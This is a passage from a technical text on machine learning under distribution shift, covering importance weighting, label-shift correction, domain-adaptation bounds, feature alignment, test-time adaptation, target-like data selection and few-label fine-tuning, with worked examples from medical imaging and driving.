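|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 90% | 30% | 1/3 | 5% |
| Night | 10% | 70% | 7 | 20% |

The detector's error rate is $0.9\times5+0.1\times20=6.5\%$ on the training distribution and $0.3\times5+0.7\times20=15.5\%$ on the target. The weighted training error is $0.9\times\tfrac13\times5+0.1\times7\times20$, which is also 15.5%.

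The weighted estimate is less precise than an ordinary one, because it depends mostly on the few night images. If all losses have the same variance, a weighted average is as precise as an ordinary average of

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

examples. This number is the *effective sample size*. For 900 day images and 100 night images, it is $1{,}000^2/5{,}000=200$, so 1,000 training examples have the statistical value of about 200 from the target. The true figure here is closer to 165, because errors vary more at night.

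Builders can make the weights less extreme to gain precision, but this adds some bias. If they take the square root of each weight and rescale, the effective sample size rises to about 615, but the estimated error falls to 10.1%, below the correct 15.5%.

Reweighting cannot supply inputs that are missing from the training data. For example, no choice of weights can add women to the all-male heart-failure dataset that *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021) describes.

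Even correct weights may not improve the model. Dockès and colleagues predicted whether participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, were smokers. They drew 90% of one sample from the youngest fifth of participants and 10% from the oldest fifth, and reversed these shares in the other sample. When the training and test samples had different age mixes, weighting improved a linear classifier but made gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees, worse. The linear model had to compromise between young and old people, and weighting shifted that compromise to suit the test sample. Gradient boosting could already fit both groups, so weighting only reduced its effective sample size. If the weights depended only on age group, they would be 1/9 and 9, and the effective size of the 90,000-example training set would be about 11,000. Gradient boosting still did much better than the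 linear model in every comparison.

The result of Zhai and colleagues is another reason to doubt this method for large neural networks, since weighting the training examples may have no effect on a model that fits all of them.

### Estimating the ratio with a classifier

Builders rarely know $P(X)$ or $Q(X)$, and estimating either is very hard for images. They can estimate the ratio without estimating the two distributions separately:

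1. Pool the training inputs with the unlabelled target inputs.
2. Train a classifier to predict which of the two samples each input came from.
3. Convert its predicted probabilities into weights.

By Bayes' rule,

$$w(x)=\frac{\Pr(\text{target}\mid x)}{\Pr(\text{training}\mid x)}\times\frac{n_{\text{training}}}{n_{\text{target}}},$$

where the second factor corrects for the sizes of the samples. In the driving example, a pool of 1,000 images from each source has 900 training and 300 target images from the daytime, so a day image comes from the target with probability 25%, and its weight is $0.25/0.75=1/3$. A night image comes from the target with probability $700/800=87.5\%$, and its weight is 7.

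The classifier's probabilities have to be accurate, not just on the right side of 50%. If it gave night images a probability of 95%, their weight would be 19 instead of 7. High accuracy is also a bad sign, because it means the two samples barely overlap. If the training and target distributions were the same, the classifier could do no better than chance.

A classifier can also separate the samples by something irrelevant to the task, such as a date stamp in the corner of each image, which would produce extreme weights for no benefit. Dockès and colleagues advise against using information that predicts which sample an example came from but is independent of the inputs and labels. Often a few variables explain the difference between the samples. If a clinic's patients differ from the training patients only in age, builders can calculate the weights from age alone.

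When no such short list exists, builders of deep networks face a circular problem, described in *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2020). To estimate the weights for complex images, they need good features, which usually come from a trained classifier, but they need the weights to train that classifier properly. Fang and colleagues found that features from an unweighted classifier were only slightly better than none. They therefore alternate between updating the weights and updating the classifier, but their method uses a small set of labelled target examples.

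### Correcting for changed class frequencies

Label shift, where only the class frequencies change, requires a different correction. Builders can estimate the new frequencies from a classifier's *confusion matrix*, which records how often it gives each prediction for each true class. Let $C_{ij}$ be the probability of predicting class $i$ when the true class is $j$, measured on labelled data that the builders kept out of training. Because the images within each class have not changed, $C$ is the same in the target. The share of target inputs that the classifier assigns to class $i$ is therefore

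$$\mu_i=\sum_j C_{ij}\,Q(Y=j).$$

The builders can count the shares $\mu_i$ without any target labels and then solve these equations for the class frequencies $Q(Y=j)$.

Suppose a classifier flags 80% of malignant masses and 10% of benign ones, and 20% of the training masses were malignant (invented numbers). At a new hospital it flags 38% of all masses. If $q$ is the hospital's share of malignant masses, then $0.8q+0.1(1-q)=0.38$, which gives $q=40\%$. The builders can retrain with weights of $0.4/0.2=2$ for malignant examples and $0.6/0.8=0.75$ for benign ones. They can also keep the model and adjust its probabilities by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of malignancy by $2/0.75\approx2.7$. A predicted probability of 30% then becomes 53%.

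This method has three requirements besides a large enough sample:

- Every class in the target must also occur in the training data.
- The classifier's predictions must distinguish the classes. If it flagged 45% of malignant masses and 35% of benign ones, an error of one percentage point in the flagged share would change the estimate of $q$ by ten points.
- The images within each class must not have changed. If a different scanner led the classifier to flag 20% of benign masses, and $q$ were still 20%, it would flag 32% of all masses, and the builders would wrongly estimate $q$ at 31%.

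With a large sample, an estimate below zero or above 100% would show that the last requirement is violated, but an estimate of 31% can look reasonable even when it is.

Under covariate shift, the probability for the mass above should stay at 30%, and under label shift it should rise to 53%. The unlabelled images can sometimes rule out label shift, which requires the target inputs to be a mixture of the training classes, but they can never rule out covariate shift, which allows any change in the inputs. To choose between the two corrections, builders need to know why the hospitals differ, for example whether the new one is a referral centre that receives more cancer cases.

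### A bound on the target risk

A well-known theorem gives a limit on the target risk without assuming either kind of shift. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove it for yes/no classification. For every model $f$ in a collection $\mathcal{H}$,

$$R_Q(f)\ \le\ R_P(f)+\tfrac12\,d(P,Q)+\lambda_{\text{joint}}.$$

The first term, $R_P(f)$, is the model's risk on the training distribution, which builders can estimate from labelled training data.

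The second term measures how much the inputs differ, in a way that depends on the available models:

$$d(P,Q)=2\sup_{g,g'\in\mathcal{H}}\Big|\Pr_P\big(g(X)\ne g'(X)\big)-\Pr_Q\big(g(X)\ne g'(X)\big)\Big|.$$

The divergence term measures the largest change, over all pairs of models, in how often the two models disagree when the inputs come from the target instead of the source. A change in the inputs that does not affect how often any pair disagrees does not count. Builders can estimate the term from unlabelled inputs by training a classifier to distinguish the source sample from the target sample. If its error rates on the two samples add up to $s$, the estimated divergence is $2(1-s)$. Strictly, this requires the best classifier among those that mark where two models disagree, which is usually infeasible to find.

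The third term is the *joint error*, the lowest sum of training and target risk that any single model in the collection achieves:

$$\lambda_{\text{joint}}=\min_{g\in\mathcal{H}}\big[R_P(g)+R_Q(g)\big].$$

The proof compares $f$ with the model $g^*$ that achieves this minimum. The target risk of $f$ is at most the target risk of $g^*$ plus the rate at which the two disagree on the target. That rate is at most $\tfrac12d(P,Q)$ higher than in training, where it is at most $R_P(f)+R_P(g^*)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

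Estimating the joint error requires target labels. Suppose the builders in the opening example train on data from the first hospital and deploy at the second. The images are the same at both, so the divergence is zero, and a model could also have zero training risk. But every model's two risks add up to 100%, so the joint error is 100%, and a model with zero training risk has a target risk of 100%. Ben-David and colleagues regard a small joint error as the relevant case for domain adaptation, because otherwise no model does well on both distributions.

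The bound is usually too loose to use as a forecast. In the driving example, the best classifier for separating the samples assigns day images to training and night images to the target. It is wrong on 10% of training images and 30% of target images, so half the divergence is 60 points if some pair of models disagrees on exactly the night images. The bound is then at least 66.5%, while the true target error is 15.5%. Estimating the divergence from $m$ unlabelled inputs per sample adds a further term,

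$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d_{\text{VC}}\log(2m)+\log(2/\delta)}{m}},$$

where $d_{\text{VC}}$ is the VC dimension of the collection and the bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. With a VC dimension of 10, a million inputs per sample and 95% confidence, this term is still about 7 points.

### Aligning features

The bound suggests training a model to use features whose distribution is nearly the same in training and target, which keeps the divergence between the two feature distributions small. According to *SIMSHIFT* (2025), a benchmark for neural networks that approximate physical simulations, methods of this kind measure the difference between the feature distributions with either a statistic or an adversary.

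The adversarial version has three parts. A feature extractor $\Phi$ turns inputs into features, a classifier $c$ predicts labels from the features, and a discriminator $D$ tries to tell whether the features came from a training input or a target input. Training solves

$$\min_{\Phi,\,c}\ \max_D\ \big[R_P(c\circ\Phi)+\mu\,A(D\circ\Phi)\big],$$

where $A$ measures the discriminator's success and $\mu$ is the weight on alignment. The feature extractor has to keep the information that predicts the training labels while removing whatever the discriminator could use. DANN, one of the methods in the DomainBed comparison, works this way. There it aligned the training environments with each other, but builders with unlabelled target inputs can align the training data with the target itself.

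Alignment reduces the divergence but can increase the joint error, which now depends on how well a single classifier can do in both environments using the new features. *Domain-Specific Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two environments. In one, the inputs are centred on −3 and the label is 1 to the right of the centre. In the other, they are centred on 3 and the label is 1 to the left of the centre. A model that predicts 1 between −3 and 3 is almost always right in both. Shifting each environment's inputs to a common centre at zero aligns them perfectly, but the same feature value then has opposite labels in the two environments. If one environment were the labelled training data and the other the unlabelled target, a classifier trained on the aligned features could be right on every training input and wrong on nearly every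 target input.

Differences in class frequencies cause a more common failure. If the features have the same distribution in both places, any classifier that uses them must flag the same share of cases in both. In the breast-mass data, 46% of the Duke masses and 26% of the Emory masses were malignant. A classifier that was perfect at Duke would flag 46% of masses at both sites, so it would be wrong about at least 20% of the masses at Emory. In general, with perfectly aligned features,

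$$R_P(f)+R_Q(f)\ \ge\ \big|P(Y=1)-Q(Y=1)\big|.$$

Without alignment, a classifier could in principle be perfect at both sites. *Contrastive Conditional Alignment based on Label Shift Calibration for Imbalanced Domain Adaptation* (2024) points out that alignment methods assume unchanged class frequencies and can make a model worse than no adaptation if the frequencies differ. One remedy is to weight the training examples by class before aligning, which requires an estimate of the target's class frequencies. The confusion matrix can provide this estimate, assuming that images of each class look the same at both sites.

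Dockès and colleagues also warn about removing a variable that drives the shift. When they removed the effect of age from the features in the UK Biobank data, predictions got worse in every comparison, because age was related to smoking as well as to the sample.

Builders cannot easily check whether alignment has worked. As *SIMSHIFT* points out, ordinary validation is impossible without target labels, so a fair test of an adaptation method has to include the rule for choosing its settings. One such rule weights the labelled validation examples by density ratio, which again assumes covariate shift.

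### Adapting the model during use

The methods described so far use the target inputs before deployment. *Test-time adaptation* changes a trained model as unlabelled inputs arrive, usually without access to the original training data.

The simplest version updates the model's normalisation statistics. Many image networks contain *batch normalisation* layers, which replace each feature value $z$ by

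$$\gamma\,\frac{z-m}{s}+\beta,$$

where $m$ and $s$ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned parameters. In ordinary use, $m$ and $s$ come from the training data. If fog makes every image paler, a feature's values may all shift, and later layers receive values they were not trained on. Recomputing $m$ and $s$ from the current batch of target images can undo such a shift.

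*Entropy minimisation* also adjusts the model to make its predictions on target inputs more confident. The entropy of a prediction, $-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$, is high when the model is unsure and zero when it gives one class a probability of 1. TENT, a widely used method, recomputes the statistics and then adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$ by one gradient step per batch to reduce the average entropy. This assumes that confident predictions tend to be correct, but a model that gave the same class a probability of 1 for every image would also have zero entropy.

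Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested both methods on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. Each photograph has one of 15 types of artificial corruption, such as noise, blur or fog, at one of five levels of severity. They used one pretrained network, batches of 200 images, and 10,000 images for each of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity. The table gives average accuracy.

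| Severity | Unchanged model | New statistics | New statistics and entropy minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9% | 90.4% | 90.9% |
| 3 | 74.9% | 86.5% | 87.6% |
| 5 | 56.5% | 79.6% | 81.4% |

New statistics alone produced most of the improvement, raising accuracy by an average of 12.2 points, compared with 13.3 for TENT. The gains were largest for noise, at 26 to 28 points, and smallest for weather effects, at about 5. New statistics reduced accuracy in 7 of the 75 combinations and TENT in 6, mostly under mild changes in brightness, fog or contrast, where the unchanged model was already at least 90% accurate. The losses were small, such as 1.1 points for TENT under the mildest brightness change.

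A third method, EATA, ignores images with uncertain predictions when it minimises entropy. In this experiment, using EATA instead of new statistics alone changed the results by only 0.09 points on average, so the filter seems to have removed nearly all the effect of entropy minimisation. Guha Majumdar and Saha also ran 256 batches in a row without resetting the models and found no collapse in accuracy, although errors could in principle build up over a longer run.

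The order in which images arrive can matter far more than how severely they are corrupted. In *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a network on the photographs in PACS, a dataset that also contains paintings, cartoons and sketches. They then adapted the network to incoming images by recomputing the statistics for each batch of 64 and averaging the predictions for each image and its mirror image. This worked well when the styles arrived mixed together or one after another. When the images were grouped by class, the adapted model's accuracy was 22.6%, compared with 50.9% for the unchanged model.

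Recomputing the mean and standard deviation for each batch probably failed here for the same reason that alignment fails when class frequencies differ. It gives each batch's features the same average and spread as the training features. If a feature is high for elephants and low for everything else, its average is high in a batch of elephants, and subtracting that average removes the evidence that the images show elephants. A clinic that sees all its suspected cancer cases on one day of the week could have this problem. It could mix several days' images before forming batches, but this would not help if its overall class frequencies differed from those in training.

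Zhang and colleagues propose obtaining labels for a few inputs in each batch and using them to choose between the adapted and unchanged models. This raised accuracy on the grouped images to 51.3%, barely higher than without adaptation. On the most severe CIFAR-10-C corruptions, where adaptation nearly always helps, their method reached 79.3%, slightly below the 79.7% from always adapting.

Standard tests tend to leave out such difficulties. *Tempora* (2026) evaluates nine adaptation methods under time limits but, like earlier work, resets the model between corruptions and draws each batch at random. A deployed model usually has no signal that conditions have changed, and its inputs rarely arrive in random order.

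Results on natural shifts are also more mixed than those on artificial corruptions. *Evaluating Test-Time Adaptation For Facial Expression Recognition Under Natural Cross-Dataset Distribution Shifts* (Turnbull, Grover and colleagues, 2026) moved models between face datasets that differ in how researchers collected and labelled the images, and found gains of up to 11.34%. Entropy minimisation did best when the target images were clean. T3A, which leaves the network unchanged and adjusts only a typical feature vector for each class, did best when the datasets were very different. *Test-Time Adaptation for EEG Foundation Models* (2026) tested large pretrained models of brain recordings on two datasets that most of the models were not pretrained on. T3A improved balanced accuracy for most models on CHB-MIT, a set of recordings from epilepsy patients, but nearly every method made the models worse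 on the sleep recordings in SleepEDF-78. Without target labels, builders would have had trouble telling which of these cases applied to them.

### Predictors that take a batch of target inputs

Test-time adaptation applies a fixed rule, such as reducing entropy, whether or not it suits the task. Builders with several training environments can instead train a model to use unlabelled inputs. The model $f(x,B)$ takes an input $x$ and a batch $B$ of other inputs from the same environment. At each training step, the builders pick an environment, draw both a batch and some labelled examples from it, and update the model to predict those labels. In deployment, they supply a batch from the target and keep the model's parameters fixed.

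For example, suppose a measurement from each image is spread evenly between 0 and 2 at hospital A, where masses measuring above 1 are malignant. At hospital B it is spread evenly between 1 and 3, and masses measuring above 2 are malignant. If the two hospitals are equally likely, a model that receives only the measurement can only guess for values between 1 and 2, which make up half the cases, so its error rate is at least 25%. With 50 other measurements from the same hospital, the model can identify the hospital by whether their average is close to 1 or 2, and then classify nearly every mass correctly.

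*Learning to Generalize Across Domains on Single Test Samples* (Xiao, Zhen and colleagues, 2022) describes an early method by Dubey and colleagues that trains a separate network to summarise an environment from hundreds of unlabelled inputs and adapts the predictions to that summary. Xiao and colleagues' own method uses only the single image being classified, and generates a classifier for it in one pass through the network. This method needs no batch and works when images from several sites arrive together, but one image contains little information about its site. *Context-Aware Self-Adaptation for Domain Generalization* (2025) trains an adaptation module on pairs of training environments, with one of each pair standing in for the target.

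There is only modest evidence that batches help on real tasks. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment on Amazon reviews, adding 20 unlabelled reviews by the same person raised average accuracy by only 1.2 points. Like other descriptions of the environment, a batch can lower the achievable error rate only if the best label for an input differs between environments and the batch helps to identify the environment.

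As with other descriptions of the environment, several rules may fit the training environments equally well. The rule "malignant if above the batch average" fits hospitals A and B, but so does "use a threshold of 1 if the average is below 1.5, and 2 otherwise". At a new hospital with measurements between 4 and 6, and malignant masses above 5, the first rule is nearly always right, while the second misclassifies half the masses. More training hospitals would help rule out the second.

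More hospitals would not help if the batch itself were ambiguous. A batch of only malignant masses from hospital A has measurements between 1 and 2, and so does a batch of only benign masses from hospital B. Without information about the class frequencies or the hospital, no model can distinguish the two batches.

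## Training on target-like samples and target labels

A few biopsy results from a new hospital give builders evidence about labels that they can't get from its images alone. If such labels are scarce, builders can also look for training data that resemble the hospital's cases. A *target-like sample* is a training example that builders collect, select, generate or alter to resemble data from the target distribution.

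### Four kinds of target-like sample

| How builders obtain it | Breast-imaging example | Resemblance they rely on | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected in the target | Images and biopsy results from the new hospital | Place of origin | The period, or the kind of patient who had a biopsy |
| Selected from a larger pool | Images in a national archive that are most like the new hospital's | Similarity in measured features | Anything the features leave out, including the correct label |
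| Generated | Synthetic images of masses in dense tissue | Realistic appearance, as judged by a person or a classifier | Details that the generator gets wrong, and the label of each image |
| Altered from existing data | Old images adjusted to the new scanner's contrast | The feature that builders changed | Every other difference between the hospitals |

Targeted augmentation, such as pasting animals onto new backgrounds, produces samples of the last kind.

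A training sample can resemble the target inputs but have a label that would be wrong in the target domain. Suppose a company wants to classify car reviews as positive or negative, and trains its model on the labelled film reviews whose vocabulary is closest to that of car reviews. The word "unpredictable" may be common in both, but it is usually praise when it describes a plot and criticism when it describes a car's steering. Selecting more film reviews with this word brings the training $P(X)$ closer to the target's, but also gives the model more examples that associate the word with a positive label, which is wrong for cars.

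### Selecting data by importance resampling

*Importance resampling* draws a subset of a large pool so that its features have roughly the same distribution as those of a small target sample. The target sample needs no labels. Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, use it to choose training text in three steps:

1. *Fit two feature distributions.* Split each document into single words and pairs of adjacent words, and assign each of these to one of 10,000 buckets. Count the entries to estimate the probability of each bucket $j$ in the target, $\hat p_j$, and in the pool, $\hat q_j$.
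2. *Compute weights.* If a document has $z_j$ entries in bucket $j$, its weight is
$$w=\prod_j\left(\frac{\hat p_j}{\hat q_j}\right)^{z_j}.$$
This is the density ratio for the bucket counts instead of the full text.
3. *Resample.* Draw the required number of documents at random without replacement, with probabilities proportional to their weights.

Suppose "tumour" is 20 times as common in the target as in the pool, and "goalkeeper" is a tenth as common. If a document contains "tumour" twice and "goalkeeper" once, and its other entries are equally common in the target and the pool, its weight is $20^2\times0.1=40$.

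OpenAI used a simpler method for GPT-3. It trained a classifier to distinguish formal text from web text and kept the web pages that scored above a partly random threshold. This method does not ensure that the selected text follows the target distribution. Keeping only the highest-scoring pages can also over-represent the documents most typical of the target.

Xie and colleagues compared these methods on The Pile, a public collection that they divided into 1.6 billion pieces of text. For each of eight classification tasks, they selected 25 million pieces, using the task's unlabelled inputs as the target sample. They continued training RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on the selected pieces, then fine-tuned it (trained it further on labelled examples) for the task. The table gives F1, a measure of classification accuracy.

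| Text for continued training | Average F1 over eight tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 82.2 |
| Random selection | 82.6 |
| Classifier with a partly random threshold | 82.9 |
| Sources chosen by experts | 83.5 |
| Highest classifier scores | 83.7 |
| Importance resampling | 83.8 |

These results are dated, since RoBERTa is very small by 2026 standards. Even in 2023, the evidence that targeted selection beats random selection was stronger than the evidence for ranking the best methods against each other. More than half of importance resampling's gain over random selection came from one task on computer science papers, where F1 rose from 67.5 to 72.9 but varied by two to three points between runs.

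Choosing the wrong target hurt performance more than using a second-best method. When Xie and colleagues trained on text selected for the least suitable of the other tasks, F1 fell by 6% on average and by 30% in the worst case. Training on text selected for a task in a different field gave an average F1 of 81.2, below the 82.2 without continued training.

Builders can check the selected text before training by measuring how much closer its word frequencies are to the target's than those of a random selection. Across eight selection methods, this measure had a correlation of 0.82 with average F1. It takes little compute, but the misleading film reviews would also score well on it, because it measures only word overlap.

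Zhai and colleagues showed that weighting training examples may not affect a large model that fits all of them. Selection avoids this problem because it removes examples altogether.

Singh and Sorrell (2025), in *Sensitivity of Stability*, study how repeatable fine-tuning is under adaptive selection, which emphasises some target examples, for instance those that would change the model most. They count a failure when two models, trained on independent samples from the same distribution, differ in risk by more than a set tolerance $\epsilon$. On MultiNLI, the failure rate was 2.2% when all examples had equal weight and over 80% for gradient-based selection, although the highly adaptive strategies performed better on the task. Training on source data first reduced failure rates by up to 30%.

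They bound the probability of failure by

$$4\exp\left(-\frac{\epsilon^2 n}{2c^2\Delta^2}\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of target examples, $c$ is a constant, and $\Delta$ measures how much the selection weights can change when one example is replaced. If $\Delta$ doubles, the same bound requires four times as many examples. With equal weights $\Delta$ is zero, so this formula implies that failures never happen. The observed 2.2% suggests that it leaves out some of the variation between samples.

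### Generating target-like data

A simulator or an image generator can produce examples that no pool contains, such as very dense tissue imaged with a new scanner. Builders usually choose the label first and then generate an input to match, so no one has to label the examples afterwards. But the quality of the labels depends on the generator. If it gives every "malignant" mass an unusually sharp edge, a classifier can learn to use the edge as a shortcut, even if the images look realistic to a radiologist.

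Generating more images also does not add information about the target. Suppose a hospital supplies 20 images of malignant masses, and 14 of them happen to show calcium deposits, although the true share there is 50%. A generator that reproduces this sample will include deposits in about 70% of its images, whether it makes a hundred or a million. Its earlier training may have taught it what calcium deposits look like, but not how common they are at this hospital.

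A network trained on synthetic images can perform poorly on real ones. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning is All You Need for Source-free Domain Adaptation*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2023) trained a network on the synthetic images in VisDA, an object recognition dataset with 152,000 synthetic and 55,000 real images in 12 categories. The network was only 47.8% accurate on real images. Fine-tuning it on ten labelled real images per category raised its accuracy to 81.2%.

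The synthetic images date from 2017, so current generators may well leave a smaller gap. Builders still need to test on real data, as the earlier drone flights showed.

### When a few labels outweigh many source examples

Suppose builders want to estimate one number in the target, such as the average correction, in millimetres, that a new scanner's measurements need. A very large source dataset gives an estimate that is off by 0.2 because the source scanner is different. Each target label gives an unbiased estimate with a variance of 1. (These numbers are invented.)

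The source estimate has a squared error of $0.2^2=0.04$, which more source data cannot reduce. The average of $n$ independent target labels has an expected squared error of $1/n$, so the two are equally accurate at 25 labels. Builders can also blend them, giving the target average a weight $w$ and the source estimate the rest. The expected squared error is then

$$\frac{w^2}{n}+(1-w)^2\,b^2,$$

where $b=0.2$ is the error of the source estimate. The best weight is $w=nb^2/(1+nb^2)$.

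| Target labels | Error of target labels alone | Best weight on target labels | Error of best blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.17 | 0.033 |
| 25 | 0.040 | 0.50 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.80 | 0.008 |
| 400 | 0.0025 | 0.94 | 0.0024 |

With 25 target labels, an equal blend of the source and target estimates has half the squared error of either estimate alone. With $n$ target labels, the best blend has a squared error of $1/(n+25)$, so using the source dataset reduces the error exactly as much as adding 25 target labels would, even if the source dataset contains a million examples.

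Builders do not normally know $b$. If the source estimate were off by 1 instead of 0.2, an equal blend with 25 labels would have a squared error of 0.26, compared with 0.04 for the target labels alone. Builders can partly check for this by comparing the average of the target labels with the source estimate. With 25 labels, the difference has a standard error of 0.2, so an error of 1 would be clear, but an error of 0.2 would be hard to distinguish from none.

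*Few-shot Adaptation to Distribution Shifts By Mixing Source and Target Embeddings* (Xue, Payani and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar blend to classifiers. A pretrained network first turns each image into a vector of features. The method then pairs every source image with a random target image of the same class, averages the two vectors with a fixed weight $s$ on the target, and trains a linear classifier on the averages. Each average is a target-like sample of the altered kind, so a handful of target images can produce thousands of samples.

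As in the illustration, the best $s$ depends on the severity of the shift, the noise in the target data and the number of labels. Xue and colleagues chose $s$ by training on half of the labelled target images and testing on the other half, then swapping the halves. On eight image datasets, the method beat the alternatives by an average of 4.3% with two labelled target images per class and 3.9% with four.

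They also show why builders should not use source data alone to decide which features to keep. In their example, one feature is pure noise in the source but determines the label for half of the target. Their own method keeps this feature, but a method that first discards features with no predictive value in the source fails on that half, however many target labels it later receives.

### Fine-tuning on a few labels per class

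Builders often fine-tune a source model on the target labels without using the source data at this stage. Lee, Seo and colleagues found that this worked well on standard benchmarks, even though it adjusted millions of parameters with a few dozen images. The table compares fine-tuning with six methods that use only unlabelled target images. For each dataset, it shows the most accurate of the six, which builders could not have identified without target labels.

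| | Office31 | OfficeHome | VLCS | Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model, unchanged | 77.6% | 59.3% | 56.7% | 29.2% |
| Best of six methods without labels | 90.2% | 72.1% | 71.3% | 31.0% |
| Fine-tuning, 1 label per class | 82.9% | 64.5% | 64.4% | 39.2% |
| Fine-tuning, 3 labels per class | 87.6% | 70.4% | 71.5% | 48.4% |
| Fine-tuning, 5 labels per class | 90.1% | 73.4% | 72.1% | 54.6% |

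The fine-tuned models also used one extra label per class to choose the learning rate. Labels helped most on the wildlife photographs in Terra Incognita, where class frequencies differ greatly between locations. Five of the six methods without labels made the model worse there, and even one labelled photograph per class was more useful than all the unlabelled ones.

The starting model mattered as much as the number of labels. On OfficeHome, Lee, Seo and colleagues compared a model trained on the source version of the task with one trained only on ImageNet, a general collection of photographs.

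| Starting model | Labels per class | Last layer only | All layers | Last layer, then all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1 | 42.6% | 31.7% | 42.6% |
| ImageNet | 3 | 60.7% | 53.4% | 60.3% |
| Source task | 1 | 62.3% | 64.5% | 63.6% |
| Source task | 3 | 66.1% | 70.4% | 71.9% |

Tuning every layer caused the ImageNet model to overfit the few labels. It helped the source model, because that model already distinguished the right classes and needed only small corrections.

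Tuning just a few layers can work even better, but the best layers to tune depend on what changed. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) tuned different parts of CLIP on the stained tissue images of Camelyon17 and on FMoW, which involves identifying buildings and land use in satellite images from different regions.

| Layers tuned | Camelyon17 | FMoW |
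|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 35.5% |
| All | 92.3% | 38.9% |
| Input layer | 95.6% | 36.0% |
| First three | 92.5% | 39.8% |
| Last three | 87.5% | 44.9% |
| Last layer | 90.1% | 36.9% |

Lee, Chen and colleagues explain that early layers process local details such as colour, while later layers combine them into shapes and objects. A change in staining should therefore be corrected near the input, and a change in building style deeper in the network. When they kept the images the same but swapped the labels, tuning the last layer worked best. Earlier studies found that retraining the last layer can beat tuning the whole network, often in tests with a shortcut feature. In those tests, the network has usually already learned the useful features and only needs to weight them differently.

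Builders who know what kind of change occurred can thus manage with fewer labels, because they know which layers to leave unchanged. The advantage over tuning all layers shrinks as the number of labels grows. Builders who don't know what changed can choose layers automatically by gradient size. This also did better than tuning all layers, but not better than choosing the best layers by hand.

### How many labels a change requires

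Ha and Chen (2025), in *When few labeled target data suffice*, prove that the number of target labels needed can depend on how many things changed instead of on the size of the model. They study linear models with $d$ inputs, and so $d$ coefficients, in which the label causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. A method that uses only target data needs on the order of $d$ labels in the worst case, even with unlimited unlabelled inputs. If the target differs from the source in only $r$ respects, the excess risk over the best linear model can be as low as the order of

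$$\frac{r}{n_{\text{target}}}+\frac{d}{n_{\text{source}}}+\frac{d}{n_{\text{unlabelled}}},$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. The large datasets determine most of the model, and the $n_{\text{target}}$ labels only have to determine the correction. With 100 inputs and 5 changes, the builders need about a twentieth as many target labels as they would without source data.

In a small example from their paper, three inputs have different averages in the source and the target. The starting model is the best source model whose average prediction is the same in both places, and its coefficients are 47/272, 59/272 and 71/272. The best target model's coefficients are all 68/272. The differences are 21/272, 9/272 and −3/272, which are in the proportions 7, 3 and −1. The builders can calculate these proportions from unlabelled inputs, so they need target labels only to determine the size of the correction,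 which is one number instead of three.

Ha and Chen analyse three kinds of change, each with its own starting model and limits on the correction:

- *A hidden factor adds variation to the inputs in $r$ directions and may also affect the label.* The builders compare source and unlabelled target inputs to find these directions, and start with a source model that ignores them. The labels then determine a correction with $r$ dimensions. The formula above is for this case.
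- *The relations among the inputs change in a way that alters $r$ coefficients of the best model.* The builders start with an ordinary source regression and penalise the total size of the changes to its coefficients, which favours changing only a few. This method doesn't need unlabelled target inputs.
- *The label affects the inputs differently.* The builders need several source environments that reveal the $r$ directions in which this effect can vary. They start with a model that relies only on features with a stable relation to the label, and the labels correct the rest. Without unlabelled target inputs, the correction needs one extra dimension.

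If the builders don't know which kind of change occurred, Ha and Chen propose starting from several models:

1. Train a candidate starting model for each kind of change and each source environment, without target labels.
2. Fine-tune each candidate on the same target labels, within the limits for its kind of change.
3. Choose the one with the lowest error on a separate set of target labels.

The number of labels required for step 3 grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so going from 9 candidates to 81 roughly doubles the labels required. The guarantee holds only if at least one candidate matches the actual change.

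They tested this on simulated data with 100 inputs, using 100 target labels for tuning and another 100 for choosing settings and candidates. The table gives excess risk.

| | Added variation, 5 directions | Changed relations among inputs, 5 coefficients | Changed effect of label, 4 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source regression | 53.6 | 1.82 | 17.3 |
| Method for this kind of change | 0.28 | 0.075 | 0.15 |
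| Worst method for another kind | 148 | 1.95 | 2.07 |
| Choice among candidates | 0.43 | 0.075 | 0.13 |
| Target regression, 2,000–2,500 labels | 0.17 | 0.013 | 0.09 |

A regression trained on only the 100 tuning labels had an excess risk above 1,000 in all three cases. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of source data, because ordinary regression is least stable when the number of labels equals the number of coefficients. The regression also did not train on the other 100 labels.

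The gains were smaller on real data. In the light tunnel, a laboratory device with controllable lamps, the task was to infer a lamp's setting from ten other variables. The other tests involved predicting moisture in corn or dry matter in mangoes from infrared measurements. The table gives mean squared error.

| | Source regression | Few target labels alone | Choice among candidates | Many target labels |
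|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light tunnel, one sensor altered | 0.281 | 0.066 | 0.057 | 0.050 |
| Corn, different instrument | 0.079 | 0.036 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Mangoes, new variety | 1.208 | 0.652 | 0.642 | 0.535 |
| Mangoes, from unripe to ripe | 1.821 | 2.062 | 1.505 | 1.256 |

For the new variety of mango, adding the source data to 60 target labels barely improved the results. The candidates also used another 120 labels to choose settings, so a regression trained on all 180 could well have done better. The proofs do not cover neural networks, but the experiments with selected layers suggest a similar principle may apply.

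### Unrepresentative labels and the wrong target

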